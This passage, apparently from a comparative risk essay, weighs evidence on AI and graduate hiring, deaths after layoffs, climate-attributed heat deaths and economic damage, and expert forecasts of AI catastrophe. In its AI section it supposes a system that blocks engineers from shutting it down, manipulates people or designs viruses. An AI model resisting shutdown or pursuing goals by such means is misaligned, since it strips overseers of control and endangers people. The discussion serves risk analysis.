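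Timing favours remote work as the earlier cause. David Deming, a Harvard economist, points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline, though it could have prolonged it. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming suggests that remote work and AI are connected, because remote work turned routine office tasks into material a machine could read. If so, part of the decline required both causes and can't be divided cleanly between them.

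Federal Reserve researchers estimate that remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). If that is right, everything else, including AI, accounts for at least 36%. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI, because their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

### Graduates looking for work

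Slower hiring does the most harm when the people turned away stay unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such unemployment in the household survey that produces the official US unemployment rate. They chose June through August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and AI was perhaps common enough in workplaces for its effects to show.

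Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates, or with young people who had no degree. The official rate omits people who want a job but have stopped looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate but still showed no significant increase. They did find some sign that unemployment rose with the availability of remote work.

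Unemployment among recent graduates was nevertheless high, at 5.7% in June compared with 4.1% among all workers, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited in KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen over three years for young people without degrees. Their jobs are much less exposed to AI, which suggests that a general slowdown caused at least part of the increase.

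Fairlie and Wu's comparison would miss any effect of AI that hit older graduates or young non-graduates as hard as recent graduates. A household survey also includes too few recent graduates to reliably detect a small rise in their unemployment. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but is serving coffee counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a New York Fed figure of 42% for this kind of underemployment among graduates in the second quarter of 2026. If graduates are taking other work, young people could hold fewer jobs exposed to AI without a jump in graduate unemployment.

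Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the same household survey and found some harm to people already in work. They estimated that unemployment among graduates in more exposed occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points. The survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so these graduates had left or lost such a job. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in the same occupations also increased, which suggests more turnover as well as more hiring.

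AI's effects on employment are hard to see across whole economies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and total employment. It also cites narrower losses, such as a 5.2% fall in writers' monthly earnings on one freelance platform within four months of ChatGPT's release. *All Quiet on the AI Front*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, used five measures of exposure to AI and also checked whether workers were changing jobs or leaving the workforce. It found no clear disruption.

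### Deaths after a layoff

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after they lost their jobs was 50% to 100% higher than expected. The excess then fell sharply, but it was still 10% to 15% twenty years later. If the excess were permanent, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life.

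Sick workers may be more likely to lose their jobs, which could produce the same pattern even if layoffs caused no deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter tested for this and concluded that it did not explain their results. They also found that men who lost more earnings had larger increases in mortality, so lower pay in later jobs may be part of the cause.

Converting these percentages into deaths requires a baseline death rate. Suppose that 400 of every 100,000 displaced workers would have died each year had they kept their jobs, a round figure for middle-aged people.

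- In the first year, a rise of 50% to 100% means 200 to 400 extra deaths.
- In the twentieth year, a rise of 10% to 15% means 40 to 60.
- If the excess dropped to that lower level straight after the first year, the total over twenty years would be between 960 (200 + 19 × 40) and 1,540 (400 + 19 × 60).

About 8,000 of the workers would have died over the same twenty years even without the layoffs. The true number of extra deaths would probably be higher than the estimated 960 to 1,540, because the excess death rate faded gradually and death rates rise with age.

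These numbers don't apply directly to AI. The men in Pennsylvania had spent years with one employer, and many had skills or pay that they couldn't take elsewhere. So far, the clearest sign of a possible AI effect is among people in their early twenties who were never hired, and their death rate is much lower. At 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people, the same percentage increases would mean 50 to 100 extra deaths per 100,000 in the first year, even if failing to get a job were as harmful as losing one, which the Pennsylvania study didn't examine. But the harm per worker could also be greater with AI. A laid-off factory worker in the 1980s could look for a job in another industry, while displaced workers would have fewer places to go if AI shrank many occupations at once.

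*Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) studied automation itself by comparing American areas with more and less exposure to industrial robots between 1993 and 2007, using differences in robot adoption that local conditions did not cause. One more robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 extra deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and about 4 per 100,000 women of that age. These rates look small beside the Pennsylvania figures because they cover everyone of that age in the area, most of whom kept their jobs. Some of the deaths were overdoses and suicides, and the toll depended partly on the supply of prescription opioids, so the same amount of automation might kill fewer people elsewhere.

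### New work or rapid replacement

Optimists expect AI to affect jobs as earlier technologies did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the spread of computers eventually brought strong growth in jobs and real wages, after an adjustment period in which some workers did better than others. New products and new kinds of task created much of the extra work. The researchers make no prediction about AI. According to Jacobs, in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US*, the investment bank Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 6% to 7% of American workers, with a temporary effect on employment.

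In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Marketplace's *The tough job market for new college grads* (2025). Jacobs also reports Amodei's prediction that American unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, doubts that companies are doing much that is creative with AI yet. He also says AI developers have an incentive to make it sound transformative because they need other firms to invest.

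The two camps disagree partly about speed. The number of people unemployed because of automation at any time is roughly the number displaced each year multiplied by the average number of years they take to find work. In a workforce of 100 million, Goldman's estimate means about 6.5 million displaced workers, or 650,000 a year if spread over ten years. If each needs six months to find a job, about 325,000 are unemployed at once, which adds 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If the same displacement happens over two years and each search lasts a year, it adds 3.25 points.

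Unemployment would have to rise by about 6 points, from 4.1%, to reach Amodei's lower figure of 10%. If displaced workers took a year to find new jobs, AI would have to displace about 6% of the workforce every year, which is nearly all of the total displacement Goldman estimates. Nothing in the payroll or survey data up to mid-2026 resembles that. A forecast for 2030 can still come true, but the change would have to be abrupt.

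Amodei's side has a better argument about what workers would do next. Displaced workers have usually found tasks that the new machines couldn't do, but advanced AI might be able to do most of the new office tasks too. The history of computers would then be a poor guide. The employment studies don't cover that case because they measure the effects of less capable systems.

### What safety nets change

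The same layoff does less harm where people can still afford food, rent and a doctor. O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani found that robots tended to cause fewer deaths in American states with more generous safety nets. States also differ in other ways, so the evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence linking robots to deaths. The pattern is consistent with the link between lost earnings and mortality in Pennsylvania.

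Unemployment benefit mainly covers the short-term loss. If a woman earning $50,000 is out of work for six months and then takes a job at $40,000 for ten years, she loses $25,000 during the search and $100,000 afterwards. A benefit that pays half her old wage for six months would replace $12,500, a tenth of the total. Retraining or a wage subsidy could do more for her, if there is a better job to train for.

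American unemployment insurance excludes almost all new graduates because it generally requires a record of recent work. If AI harms people mainly by slowing hiring, the largest existing programme for job loss will not cover most of them. Mass unemployment would also strain the programme, because claims would rise while fewer people paid tax on their wages. More productive companies might make up the shortfall, but only if governments taxed them and passed the money on to the unemployed.

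### Probability, severity and timing

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some American office jobs since 2022, but how much is uncertain. For the most exposed fifth of occupations, estimates of the gap by June 2026 run from about 18 percentage points down to 8, with a range that includes zero, and any part of it could have a cause other than AI. The data up to then showed no displacement across the whole American economy. None of the forecasters quoted here gives a probability for unemployment of 10% or more by 2030. The evidence so far is against a high probability, but it can't justify one near zero while AI systems keep improving.

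The harm to one person ranges from a delayed career to an early death. If the Pennsylvania results applied to middle-aged workers, each million displaced would mean 2,000 to 4,000 extra deaths in the first year and roughly 10,000 to 15,000 over twenty years. Among young people who aren't hired, there could be almost no extra deaths, and the main harm would be lost income and experience.

That harm may have begun already, and German managers expect less hiring over the next two years. A person can recover from a bad start, though Lambert and Schindler cite evidence of lasting damage to people who enter a weak job market. Employers may be affected later, since the beginners they don't train now can't become the experienced staff they will want in ten years. Governments could extend benefits to new graduates within a few years, but bringing back training posts depends on thousands of employers,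 each of which can save money by leaving the training to others.

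## Climate change: deaths now and larger losses later

Climate researchers, like economists who study automation, have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can calculate how many graduates firms would have hired without AI, but climate researchers can use physics to estimate fairly well how hot a city would be without human greenhouse gas emissions. They have used these estimates mostly to study deaths from heat.

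### From a hot day to a climate death

Attribution starts with how deaths vary with temperature. Researchers compare the number of deaths in a city each day with the temperature on that day and the days before it, over many years. Deaths are usually lowest at some comfortable temperature and rise on either side of it. The relative risk (RR) of a hot day is the risk of dying on it divided by the risk on a comfortable day. If D people would die on a comfortable day, then

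heat deaths = (RR − 1) × D

Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026), in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, estimated how many heat deaths in 854 cities were due to human-made warming. They used weather records and climate models to estimate how much of each city's warming was due to people, and subtracted that from the recorded temperatures. They then calculated heat deaths at both sets of temperatures and took the difference.

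Suppose a city where 100 people die on a comfortable day has warmed by 2.5°C.

| Day | Heat deaths at the actual temperature | Heat deaths if it were 2.5°C cooler | Deaths due to warming | Share due to warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm (30°C, RR 1.20) | 20 | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| Very hot (35°C, RR 1.60) | 60 | 36 | 24 | 40% |

Climate change causes only some heat deaths, because some people would have died of heat anyway. Warming can kill more people on a very hot day than on a milder one yet account for a smaller share of the heat deaths, because the very hot day would have been dangerous without it. In European cities, warming accounted for 65% of heat deaths in summer 2026, but only 57% in the worst two weeks. The share was about 80% in Estonia, Bulgaria and Finland, where the summer was fairly cool and few people died of heat.

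Vicedo-Cabrera, Scovronick and colleagues published the first large multi-country estimate of heat deaths due to climate change in *The burden of heat-related mortality attributable to recent human-induced climate change* (2021). They attributed 37% of warm-season heat deaths in 732 locations across 43 countries between 1991 and 2018 to human-made warming. Shares for recent years are higher because the world is warmer. Barnes and colleagues found that the share in European cities rose from 39% in 2000 to 68% in 2025. Heat deaths in their simulated climate without warming hardly changed over that time.

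The same team's follow-up, *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe in summer 2026*, estimated 50,391 heat deaths between June and August, of which 32,619 were due to warming (95% range 26,078 to 38,237). The total is more than double the 24,572 estimated for 2025, but part of the increase comes from newer population figures and death rates. With the older data, the total for 2026 is 45,492, 85% more than in 2025.

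Barnes and colleagues based their estimates on the link between heat and deaths from 2000 to 2019, so they would miss any protection from newer air conditioning and any added harm from people becoming older and frailer. Their totals also tend to be higher than official ones. For summer 2025 they estimated 416 heat deaths in London and 544 in Madrid, while official estimates were 317 and 451. The gaps are within the margins of error, and official estimates often cover different days and age groups. The share of deaths due to warming is more reliable than the number of deaths, because a mistake about the population affects the estimates both with and without warming.

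### Yearly totals that count different things

The Lancet Countdown, a yearly assessment of climate and health led by University College London, estimated that heat killed an average of 540,800 people a year worldwide between 2016 and 2023. It attributed about 369,900 of those deaths to climate change, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA’s young and old at greater risk* (2026). WAM's *Climate change is a growing health emergency, Lancet Countdown warns* (2026) reports that heat deaths were nearly 36% higher than in the previous decade. Population growth and ageing probably explain part of that rise.

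Hundessa, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Global excess deaths associated with heatwaves in 2023*, counted only deaths in heatwaves, which they defined as two or more days in a row with an average temperature higher than on 95% of days at that place.

The World Health Organization projects that climate change will cause 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. The figure comes from a 2014 assessment that added up deaths from four causes. For 2030, the assessment projected 95,000 deaths from childhood undernutrition, 60,000 from malaria, 48,000 from diarrhoea and 38,000 from heat among older people.

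| Estimate | Deaths a year | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet Countdown, all heat deaths | 540,800 | 2016–2023 | Heat deaths that would have happened anyway, plus those due to warming |
| Lancet Countdown, attributed | 369,900 | 2016–2023 | Heat deaths due to warming |
| Hundessa and colleagues | 96,900 | 2023 | Heatwave deaths due to warming |
| Barnes and colleagues | 32,619 | Summer 2026 | Heat deaths due to warming in 854 European cities |
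| World Health Organization | 250,000 | 2030–2050 | Projected deaths from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat |

The Lancet Countdown attributed 71.5% of 710,000 heat deaths in 2023, or about 508,000, to climate change. That is more than five times the estimate by Hundessa and colleagues for the same year. Much of the gap probably comes from hot days outside heatwaves. Each raises the death rate only slightly, but there are many of them.

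The WHO and Lancet Countdown totals both include heat, so adding them would count some deaths twice. The WHO's projection for heat also looks far too low now, partly because it covers only older people. Replacing it with the Lancet Countdown's 369,900 gives about 573,000 deaths a year from all four causes. The figure is rough because it combines a recent estimate with an old projection.

The totals also leave out many deaths. *Refining methods for attributing health impacts to climate change* reports that a review found only twenty studies estimating the present health effects of climate change. *Health losses attributed to anthropogenic climate change* (Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) notes that such studies mostly cover heat and extreme weather, and mostly in rich countries. Hundessa and colleagues estimated 2 heatwave deaths per million people in Africa, compared with 120 per million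 in southern Europe. Africa's much younger population would explain part of the difference, but death records are also scarce in much of the continent.

Death counts don't show how many years of life each victim lost. People aged 85 or older made up 45% of the heat deaths in European cities in summer 2026, and most of them would have had fewer years left than a typical road victim. But Our World in Data's *How many people die from extreme temperatures* estimates that most people who die from heat or cold lose a year or more of life.

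### Deaths that warming prevents

Warming also makes cold days rarer, and cold kills far more people than heat. *Are there more cold deaths than heat deaths?* (Alahmad, Tobias and colleagues, 2025) cites a global estimate of about 4.6 million deaths a year from cold and 489,000 from heat.

Cold accounts for more deaths than heat mostly because so many days count as cold. In Barcelona, deaths from heart disease are lowest when the day's average temperature is 23.6°C, and researchers count anything below that as cold, including weather most people would call mild. On the hottest day in 19 years, the risk of such a death was 2.4 times the minimum, compared with 1.5 times on the coldest day. Yet cold accounted for 10,772 of these deaths over the 19 years and heat for 556, because most days were slightly cooler than 23.6°C and very few were extremely hot.

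Cold kills so many people that if warming has prevented about one cold death in thirteen, it has prevented as many deaths as the Lancet Countdown attributes to extra heat. In Europe, warming may have prevented more deaths than it caused. Hajdu (2025) estimated in a working paper that recent changes in temperature led to a net 869,000 fewer deaths there between 2015 and 2024. Deaths increased in summer but fell by more in the other seasons. This doesn't contradict Barnes and colleagues, whose main estimates cover only June to August.

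Further warming should worsen the balance between heat and cold deaths. The risk of death rises more steeply as temperatures climb above the comfortable level than as they fall below it, so each extra degree tends to add more heat deaths and prevent fewer cold ones. Alahmad and colleagues cite projections for more than 800 European cities in which the drop in cold deaths is unlikely to offset the rise in heat deaths. Schneidewind (2026) found that climate change already adds more to the years of life lost to heat than it removes from those lost to cold, but only in percentage terms. Cold losses start from a much larger total, so a small percentage fall in them can still outweigh a large percentage rise in heat losses.

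The people saved by warming also live in different places from those it kills. The Climate Impact Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, projected the combined effect of heat and cold on deaths in 2050. According to Eco-Business' *Heat inequality*, the lab expects 391,000 extra deaths a year in lower-income countries and 39,000 in higher-income ones, although the two groups have similar populations. Death rates would fall in Scandinavia and rise by more than 60 per 100,000 in Niger and Burkina Faso.

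Much of the difference between countries in the projected rise in deaths is due to wealth. Djibouti and Kuwait are both very hot, but deaths are projected to rise by 55 per 100,000 people in Djibouti and by 25 in Kuwait, which can afford more cooling.

A ranking based on total harm should use the net change in deaths, which for temperature is uncertain today and could be close to zero. Deaths from hunger, disease and floods are added to that change. The figure of 369,900 heat deaths is better established, and it is the right one for a government deciding how much to spend on protecting people from heat.

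### What Britain expects by the 2030s

The *Fourth UK Climate Change Risk Assessment Technical Report* (Lowe, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) assessed 41 risks and 3 opportunities. It rated the impact of more than half of these 44 items as High or Very High by the 2030s, even though Britain's wealth and mild climate should make it one of the countries that cope best.

Thirteen climate risks and one opportunity reach the "Very High" level in at least one of the UK's four nations by the 2050s, even with the protective measures now planned. "Very High" means billions of pounds of damage a year, thousands of deaths a year or the loss of whole groups of species. About a third of the 14 have already reached that level. Heat contributed to almost 3,000 deaths in the summer of 2022, and Lowe and colleagues expect the yearly toll to rise by several thousand by the 2050s. About a quarter of properties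 in England are expected to be at risk of flooding.

These ratings measure impact under a given amount of warming and are not probabilities. They also can't be compared directly with those of the previous assessment in 2021, because the "Very High" category is new. Lowe and colleagues' expert judgement is that the risks have increased since then.

The assessment gives odds for some weather events. Britain first recorded 40°C in 2022, and there is a 50% chance that it will do so again within 12 years. That would be about 5.6% a year if the odds were constant, but they are rising.

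### Delayed harm and tipping points

Carbon dioxide causes most of its warming within about ten years of its release, but the warming lasts for centuries. The IPCC expects the global temperature to roughly stop rising once net emissions reach zero. The temperature would not fall for a very long time unless people removed carbon dioxide from the air. Past emissions therefore commit the world to the warming it already has, while most further warming depends on future emissions.

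People have warmed the planet by about 1.4°C, and Barnes and colleagues cite a projection of another 1.4°C by 2100 under current policies. Mail & Guardian reports the Lancet Countdown's range for warming by the end of the century as 2.6°C to 3.4°C, down from 3°C to 3.5°C in 2016.

Replacing power stations, vehicles and heating systems takes decades. Heat warnings and cool public rooms can reduce deaths much sooner, but they don't stop the warming.

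Oceans and ice respond more slowly than the air. According to the IPCC, sea level will rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming is limited to 1.5°C, and by 2 to 6 metres if it is limited to 2°C. Some parts of the climate system may also have tipping points, levels of warming beyond which a change continues by itself. In a 2022 paper in *Science*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated these levels and how long each change would take.

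| System | Warming at the tipping point (range) | Time for the change (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs die off | 1.5°C (1 to 2) | About 10 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation collapses | 4°C (1.4 to 8) | 50 years (15 to 300) |
| Amazon rainforest dies back | 3.5°C (2 to 6) | 100 years (50 to 200) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 1.5°C (1 to 3) | 2,000 years (500 to 13,000) |
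| Greenland ice sheet collapses | 1.5°C (0.8 to 3) | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) |

Because the ranges are wide, nobody knows whether the world has already passed some of these tipping points. The point of no return can also come long before the harm. Warming this century could commit Greenland's ice to melting, which would force people to move cities inland over thousands of years. The Atlantic circulation, which carries heat northwards and keeps western Europe mild, would probably take more warming to collapse but could do so within a lifetime. Lowe and colleagues say the likelihood of passing a tipping point in the next few decades is uncertain but increases with warming.

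### Claims of mass death

Some widely quoted claims put the possible death toll in the billions. *Planetary Solvency*, a 2025 report from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, pairs warming of 3°C or more by 2050 with over 4 billion deaths. That number belongs to the worst category in a table of risks and doesn't come from a model of harvests, disease or heat. Warming of 3°C by 2050 would also be far faster than current policies imply.

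In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), the economist R. Daniel Bressler estimated 83 million extra deaths by 2100, or about a million a year on average, if emissions stay high enough to warm the world by 4.1°C. This is more warming than the Lancet Countdown's range, but he counted only deaths from changes in temperature.

For warming to kill billions of people rather than 83 million, it would have to cause famine, war or state collapse on an unprecedented scale. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have neglected these possibilities, such as harvests failing in several exporting countries at once. They are right that a lack of studies isn't evidence of safety. But deaths from famines and floods fell steeply over the twentieth century while the world warmed, because countries became richer and better at warning people and moving food. Anyone predicting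 billions of deaths would have to explain why these protections would fail almost everywhere, and nobody has shown how likely that is.

### Shifting estimates of economic damage

Economists have changed their estimates of the damage several times. In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel estimated that unchecked warming would leave average incomes 23% lower in 2100 than they would otherwise be. In 2016 William Nordhaus, the Nobel-winning climate economist, used a model in which 3°C of warming costs about 2% of world income.

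Much of the disagreement is about whether a hot year does lasting damage. Suppose heat reduces a country's output by 0.2% in a bad year. If the economy recovers fully, the loss ends there. If heat takes 0.2 percentage points off growth every year, the economy is about 14% smaller after 75 years than it would otherwise have been. Economic records are too short and noisy to settle which is closer to the truth.

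In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They estimated that past emissions and slow-changing energy systems had already committed the world to a 19% loss of income within 26 years, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. A network of central banks used the work in its scenarios for testing banks.

Other economists then found that the result depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan. Without that country, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. A separate critique showed that the paper understated its uncertainty because it treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data and the method, which reduced the projected mid-century loss to about 17% and widened the range to 6–31%. They agreed that the changes were too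 large for a correction, and *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025.

The retraction removes one of the most quoted estimates, but it doesn't show that the damage will be small. Lowe and colleagues report that even the most cautious estimates for Britain are well above 1% of national income. Such losses are measured against a world without further warming. If the world economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a 17% loss after 26 years would still leave it about 39% larger than at the start, though some countries would do much worse than this average.

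### Probability, severity and timing

Warming is almost certain to cause heat deaths somewhere in any given year. Even the low end of the range for European cities in summer 2026 is about 26,000 deaths. It is much less certain whether warming today causes more temperature-related deaths than it prevents worldwide over a whole year, though the Climate Impact Lab projects a clear net increase by 2050.

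Climate change now causes roughly 370,000 heat deaths a year, before subtracting any cold deaths avoided, plus an uncertain number of deaths from hunger and disease. The Lancet Countdown also estimates that heat cost workers $1.07 trillion in potential income in 2025. The loss was equivalent to 3.9% of national income in South-East Asia and 0.2% in Europe.

Climate change is already causing harm, and the harm will probably grow until net emissions reach zero. The extra heat will last for centuries after that, although people can keep reducing the deaths it causes.

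Warming of 3°C by 2100 is a realistic possibility because it is within the range projected under present efforts. No data or tested model can establish the probability that such warming would kill a tenth of humanity. Calculated tolls reach tens of millions of deaths over the century, and figures in the billions rest on speculation about how societies would break down.

Most of this harm would come after 2050, and the ice sheets would take many centuries more to collapse. The time left to prevent it is much shorter, because the energy systems people build in the next few decades will largely determine how hot the world gets. People could not restore a collapsed ice sheet or an extinct species within their lifetimes.

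## Advanced AI: a catastrophe known only through forecasts

Researchers can check climate models against recorded temperatures and deaths, but for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, they can only describe how it might happen and ask people to estimate its probability. The estimates range from well below 1% to more than 50%, partly because respondents have different outcomes and periods in mind.

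### Three routes

The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse. Forecasters who considered how AI could kill a large share of humanity mentioned engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and an AI-driven escalation to nuclear war, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. In such cases AI worsens an existing danger, and people may still be the ones who decide to attack.

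People could also lose control of an AI system, so that it does harm its operators did not intend and cannot stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains that a system may use dangerous or illegal means to pursue the goal people set for it. A system told to keep a power grid running might block engineers who try to switch the system off, because it could then no longer run the grid. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, thinks such a system could manipulate people, design viruses and carry out cyberattacks.

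The slowest route is a gradual loss of human influence. Companies and armies hand work and decisions to AI because their rivals do, until people depend on systems they no longer direct. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) lists this among the dangers of an AI race, along with automated warfare in which accidents escalate beyond anyone's control. The loss of influence could be permanent without anyone being killed, so forecasts that count only deaths omit it.

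### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity, argued in teams and wrote down their reasons. Some were specialists in AI or another threat, and the others were "superforecasters", chosen mainly for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), superforecasters have stayed accurate over several years, but the evidence for this comes from geopolitical questions.

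In May and June 2026, FRI put a similar question to its regular panel, which has different AI experts. The table shows the median forecasts, taken from Hadshar's summary of the tournament, written with FRI, and from Insider.gr. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. AI must be the cause in both cases.

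| Respondents | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

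In 2022 the experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rose tenfold, even though less time remained, while their estimate for 2100 hardly changed. The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 more than halved, perhaps only because FRI asked different experts.

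The order of two dangers can depend on the severity threshold. In 2022 the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and AI a 2.13% chance, but they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% compared with 0.074%).

Forecasters give much higher probabilities to less severe harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave many AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing at least a million deaths or $100 billion of damage within five years.

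The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to assume either slow or rapid progress in AI. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

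Using these forecasts requires some idea of how likely rapid progress is, but FRI's published figure for that is hard to interpret. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, FRI described the figure as the probability of rapid progress, but it had asked the panellists what percentage of them would call progress rapid, looking back in 2030.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

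Surveys of AI researchers give higher figures than the tournament. The research group AI Impacts has run such surveys since 2016. It conducted its fourth in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a way that is "similarly permanent and severe". The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026, in Hungarian). In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

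The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers surveyed gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

This 10% isn't directly comparable to the tournament experts' 3% for extinction, because the AI Impacts question also covers disempowerment, which people could survive, and sets no deadline.

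The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 10% replied. Of those who answered, 51% gave at least 10%, but the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the others would have given at least 10%, to about 95%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey can't show where the true share lies. According to Portfolio, the survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less there.

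People who seek out the subject tend to be much more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard who were asked an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before a talk on the subject. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, though the wording had changed and AI had advanced for two more years.

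The same caution applies to the figures that have made headlines since September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on keeping AI in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down.

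Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews with current and former staff of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers found people through their own contacts and admit that the sample is unrepresentative. The interviewees know the latest systems better than most survey respondents do, which is a reason to take their descriptions of the technology seriously, but the views of a few volunteers can't be taken as typical of their colleagues.

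### Why arguing did not bring the two sides together

The participants in the 2022 tournament had four months and cash incentives to persuade one another, but neither side changed its views much. They disagreed partly because sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and others would fight back. Worried participants replied that an AI system might have many methods and need to succeed only once. They also expected people to give AI control of critical systems because it would be so efficient.

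The point about remote places is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than a catastrophe, and both groups gave it a lower probability. But it doesn't make disempowerment less likely, because an AI system could run the economy and the armies while leaving remote villages alone.

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. After the tournament, FRI asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

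*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Being wrong about 2100 won't embarrass a forecaster as soon as being wrong about next year's election would. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were about the long run.

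The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group at 0.12%. The participants looked for events in the next few years that would change their minds, but the events they found would explain little of the gap.

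People who start this far apart can still disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, even if they interpret new evidence in the same way. Suppose that both groups see a warning sign that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Under the rules of probability, each group should multiply its odds of catastrophe by ten. The concerned group goes from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 71% (odds of 10 to 4), while the sceptical group goes from 0.12% to about 1.2%.

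Nobody knows which side is better at this kind of forecast. For forecasts beyond 2030, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say (reciprocal scoring). The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, both far below the medians of their groups. These low estimates favour the sceptics if people who predict others' opinions well also predict AI well. But the superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom know one another, and the best fifth of AI experts was just five people.

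### When advanced AI might arrive

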